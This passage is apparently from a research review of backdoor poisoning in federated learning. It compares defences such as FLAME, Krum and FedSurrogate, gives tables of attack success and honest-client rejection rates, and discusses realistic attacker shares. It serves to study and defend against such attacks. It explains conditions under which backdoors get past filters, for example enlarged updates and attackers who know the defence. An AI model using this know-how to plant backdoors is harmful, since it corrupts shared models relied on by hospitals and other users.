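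The last family of methods inspects how a model behaves. Besides Neural Cleanse, it includes pruning, which removes neurons that seem to serve only the backdoor, on the assumption that the normal task uses different ones. These methods assume that a backdoor leaves a sign in the model's behaviour that honest mistakes do not.

Filters and comparisons with trusted data also need access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

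### Tests with noisy honest clients

The obvious experiment would put honest clients with wrong labels and backdoor attackers in the same training run, then report both attack success and how often the server rejects honest updates. Such experiments seem to be very rare.

Gupta, Luo and Ngo (2022), in *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need*, studied a closely related problem. They mixed several types of attacker with honest but unreliable clients, and their defence used each client's recent and older gradients to treat the two groups differently. It was more accurate than the defences they compared it with. But the unreliable clients had blurred or low-resolution images rather than wrong labels, and the attackers flipped labels or corrupted their updates rather than planting triggers.

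*Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* (2026) describes separate set-ups for noisy labels and malicious clients. In the first, 30% of clients have 50% or 80% of their labels wrong. In the second, 20% of clients are malicious, and some of the attacks are backdoors.

Research on noisy clients has mostly developed separately from research on backdoors and has a different aim. *Tackling Noisy Clients in Federated Learning with End-to-end Label Correction* (2024) detects clients with many wrong labels so it can correct the labels and keep the clients, whereas a backdoor filter might remove the same clients.

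*Federated Noisy Client Learning* (2021) reports that honest clients with noisy labels distort the deeper layers of the shared model more than the early ones. Several backdoor defences check for suspicious changes in deep layers, so they might flag label noise as an attack. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens.

### How many honest clients do filters reject?

Some studies do report false rejections when honest clients hold different mixtures of classes. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight defences with 20 clients, four of them malicious. All 20 took part in every round. The table gives some of its CIFAR-10 results when every attacker used the complete trigger.

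| Defence | Attackers caught | Honest clients rejected | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 99.8% | 90.3% |
| FLShield | 12.5% | 9.3% | 99.7% | 90.1% |
| AlignIns | 33.5% | 40.3% | 87.8% | 87.8% |
| FLAME | 99.8% | 31.9% | 1.9% | 83.2% |
| Snowball, shortened version | 100% | 87.6% | 5.0% | 69.9% |
| FedSurrogate | 99.8% | 9.1% | 1.6% | 87.9% |

FLAME stopped the attack, but it rejected almost a third of the honest clients and reduced clean accuracy by seven percentage points. Its false-rejection rate was 31–32% on all four image collections and all three attacks, which suggests that its filtering rule caused most of the rejections. A filter that always kept the smallest possible majority, 11 of the 20 clients, would reject at least five of the 16 honest ones, or 31%. Snowball's 88% corresponds to 14 of the 16 honest clients.

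FedSurrogate, Abacha and colleagues' defence, is designed to correct this kind of mistake. It first groups clients using the layers where their updates disagree most. It then readmits suspects whose updates have matched the overall direction of training over several rounds. For the remaining suspects, it replaces only the suspicious layers with those of a similar trusted client and gives the result less weight. The method assumes that most clients are honest. Across all the tests, it rejected between 1% and 9% of honest clients, and attack success was about 2% or less.

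FedSurrogate did not have the lowest false-rejection rate in every test, although Abacha and colleagues say it did. In their results against Neurotoxin on CIFAR-100, FoolsGold caught 99.8% of attackers and rejected 1.0% of honest clients, while FedSurrogate caught 98.8% and rejected 7.9%.

An average rejection rate can also hide which clients are rejected. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) tested a defence called FedMAST on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of whom took part in each round. FedMAST combines several measurements of each update with a record of the client's earlier ones, so it needs client identities that stay the same. The main tests started with a history of 50 attack-free rounds. Across six attacks, the attack success rate was 0.9% to 2.6%, and FedMAST rejected 4% to 24% of honest updates.

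These rejections were concentrated in a few clients, five of which had 69% of their updates rejected, compared with 13.5% for honest clients overall. In the one attack examined more closely, the clients rejected most often had a mix of classes similar to everyone else's, so their data was not obviously unusual.

Clean accuracy hardly fell, but all the clients had CIFAR-10 images, so others could supply what the rejected clients would have taught the model. If the server kept rejecting a hospital with unusual patients, the model might never learn to make correct predictions for those patients, and average accuracy would barely fall.

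*FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the strictness of the filter in every round. When updates are close together, the server exaggerates their differences to expose subtle attacks. It exaggerates less when they are far apart, to avoid filtering out honest clients with unusual data. It then finds a core group of clients with very similar updates and keeps the clients whose updates are closest to that group's average.

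FAROS assumes that most clients in each round are honest. In tests with 200 clients, 20 per round, its results table gives attack success rates below 4% for three attacks on two image collections, but the text gives higher figures for some of the same tests, such as 4.67% instead of 2.67%. The paper reports no false-rejection rates. These matter because updates that are close together may only mean that nobody is attacking, and because the algorithm keeps a preset number of clients. If that number is smaller than the number of honest clients, the algorithm must reject some of them even without an attacker.

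### Defences under common settings

Studies of defences often use different attacks, data and training settings, which makes their results hard to compare. In BackFed, Dao and colleagues tested many defences under common conditions. Attackers controlled 10% of clients and targeted an already well-trained model. In the main tests, they sent updates of ordinary size whenever the server selected them during a 300-round period. A separate test used enlarged updates in a single round. The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack period.

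| Defence | Patch | Rare inputs | Optimised trigger (A3FL) | Patch, enlarged updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58% | 47% | 97% | 99% |
| Median | 60% | 51% | 99% | 50% |
| Trimmed mean | 83% | 57% | 100% | 1% |
| Krum | 5% | 33% | 32% | 76% |
| Length limit | 49% | 47% | 90% | 0% |

The length limit and the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging, almost completely stopped the enlarged updates. Neither did much against ordinary-sized updates that arrived over many rounds. Krum had the opposite pattern. It worked against the patch, but it used only one client's update per round and discarded the other nine. On handwritten characters from 3,550 writers, Krum reduced the patch attack's success rate from 65% to 0.2%, but the rare-input attack succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 92% under plain averaging.

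The trimmed mean appears to have made the patch attack more successful, but a difference in the server's step size could explain part of this result. Dao and colleagues found that when the server takes smaller steps, a backdoor develops more slowly and lasts longer. Plain averaging showed a similar pattern, with a weaker backdoor that lasted 263 rounds after the attack, compared with 20 under the trimmed mean.

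IBA, another attack with an optimised trigger, succeeded 100% of the time under every defence in the table when attackers used ordinary-sized updates. However, its trigger worked up to 60% of the time before the attackers had poisoned anything, so part of its success comes from an existing weakness in the model, which no filter on updates can remove.

BackFed also measures how accurately filters pick out attackers. With ten attackers among 100 clients and ten clients per round, about a third of rounds contain no attacker, and the others contain 1.5 on average. If a filter rejected every client in the rounds with an attacker, about 15% of its rejections would therefore be correct, which is the baseline for judging the results.

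FLAME did worse, catching 11.5% of malicious updates in the patch attack, and only 4% of the updates it rejected were malicious. A detector called Indicator caught 99% of malicious updates in the rare-input attack, but just 14% of its rejections were correct, about the same as if it had rejected every update. Multi-Krum did much better, with 83% on both measures, and reduced the patch attack's success to 12%. But Dao and colleagues gave it the number of attackers in each round, which a real server would not know.

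FLAME detected nearly all attackers in Abacha and colleagues' tests, where the same four attackers were present in every round. It detected hardly any in BackFed, where attackers came and went at random and the model was already trained. Less obvious settings matter too. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) found that attacks were less successful when honest clients used a higher learning rate. A defence's result in one set-up is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work in another.

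### Combining a filter with a repair

*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why a single defence tends to miss some attacks. It describes an attack by its deviation $\delta$, the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one. Filters and robust averaging work above some deviation $\delta_1$, because such updates stand out or the server limits their effect. Fine-tuning the shared model on clean data works below some deviation $\delta_2$, because it can erase a weak backdoor without harming the model much. If a server uses both and $\delta_2$ is at least as large as $\delta_1$, the two defences together cover every deviation.

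It is a conjecture that any pair of defences meets this condition. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, up to eight of them malicious. The attackers knew the defence and its settings, and saw all the honest updates before sending their own. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least half of the time. The last two columns give the results with eight attackers for defences that survived, and with the smallest number of attackers that succeeded for the others.

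| Defence | Attackers needed without fine-tuning | Attackers needed with fine-tuning | Attack success with fine-tuning | Clean accuracy with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 14% | 75% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 27% | 76% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 36% | 80% |
| Length limit | 1 | 4 | 68% | 84% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 85% | 79% |

Three combinations withstood eight attackers, and also withstood them on handwritten digits and when clients had different mixtures of classes. The test was demanding because real attackers would rarely know so much. Fenaux and colleagues call these combinations "undefeated", meaning that attack success stayed below 50%. A model that gives the attacker's answer for a third of triggered images would meet that standard but would hardly be safe. The result also depends on how close the tested attacks came to the strongest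 possible ones.

Clean accuracy in the three surviving combinations was between 75% and 80%, compared with about 85% for an undefended model under attack. The server also needed 2,000 clean images, which is 4% of the training data and slightly fewer than the average client held. If this small dataset contains no rare cases, fine-tuning on it could weaken what the model has learned about them from a few clients.

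Fenaux and colleagues do not report false rejections. With Krum, at least 11 of the 12 honest clients contribute nothing in each round. Since fine-tuning removes weak backdoors, a server might use a more lenient filter and keep more honest clients, but they did not test this.

### Voting instead of filtering

A server can also avoid deciding which updates are malicious. Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, train many models on different groups of clients and take a majority vote of the models' predictions. They guaranteed 88% accuracy on handwritten digits with 20 malicious clients among 1,000, whatever those clients did.

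The guarantee is simplest when each client belongs to only one group, because each attacker can then corrupt at most one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the correct class to a rival, which cuts the lead by two. If the correct class leads by $v$ votes, $m$ attackers leave it with a lead of at least $v - 2m$. Suppose 20 models classify an image of a frog, with 16 votes for "frog", three for "bird" and one for "ship". The lead is 13, so six attackers can't change the answer, but seven could.

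An honest client with noisy labels is less of a problem, because the server doesn't have to decide whether it is malicious. It can still make its own group's model less accurate, which reduces the lead in the vote. Unusual data cause more trouble. If each client has only a few classes, a randomly formed group may lack some classes, and its model will misclassify examples of them.

Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026), in *CARVY-FL*, mix clients with different data in each group instead of grouping them at random. In their tests, each of 100 clients had images from only two of ten classes. The server used the clients' first updates to estimate which had similar data, then spread similar clients across 20 groups so that every group covered all ten classes. With 50 handwritten digits per client, this guaranteed an accuracy above 80% with up to five attackers, while random groups guaranteed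 it with up to two. Against real backdoor attacks with eight attackers, it reduced attack success by about 50% on digits and 40% on clothing pictures compared with random groups.

The advantage sometimes disappeared with 10 or 11 attackers, who could then reach half of the groups. The guarantee also assumes that attackers do not affect how the server forms the groups. Random groups based on client identifiers meet this assumption, but CARVY-FL forms groups from the clients' own updates.

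Voting becomes harder to run in large federations because the number of groups must grow with the number of attackers. If 0.1% of ten million phones were malicious, there would be 10,000 attackers. In the worst case, the server would need more than 20,000 separate models to outvote them.

### How many attackers are realistic?

Researchers often assume that attackers control a large share of the clients. BackFed uses 10%, Abacha and colleagues use 20%, and Fenaux and colleagues go up to 40%. *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2025) tests shares of up to 45%. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) allows any share below half and calls this a standard assumption. By contrast, *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) treats about 1% as realistic for most deployments.

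The plausible share of compromised clients depends on the size of the federation. One compromised hospital in a group of ten is 10% of the members, while 10% of ten million phones would be a million compromised devices. Tests with 20 clients and one or two attackers are therefore relevant to small groups of organisations, but eight dishonest members out of 20 would be extraordinary.

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues made this criticism early on in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022). In the first version, from 2021, they objected that earlier studies often used "impractically high percentages" of compromised clients, and concluded that federated learning was more robust than people believed. However, they focused on attacks meant to make the model less accurate overall, not on backdoors.

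Their conclusion may not carry over to backdoors. Sabotage has to overcome honest clients' training on ordinary data, and it shows up as lower accuracy. A backdoor doesn't have to overcome that training or lower accuracy. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction experiment, 0.01% of clients were enough to plant one when those clients enlarged their updates.

A filter that relies on an honest majority is safer when a smaller share of clients is malicious. If a server draws 20 clients per round from a large pool in which 40% are malicious, attackers make up at least half of the round about 24% of the time, so the filter will often fail. If 20% are malicious, attackers make up at least half in about 0.3% of rounds, and if 1% are, this practically never happens.

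But false rejections become a bigger problem when attackers are rare. Suppose a filter catches every attacker and wrongly rejects 5% of honest clients, which would be a good result by the standards of these studies. Among 10,000 clients with 20% attackers, it rejects 2,000 attackers and 400 honest clients. With 0.1% attackers, it rejects ten attackers and about 500 honest clients, so 98% of the clients it rejects are honest.
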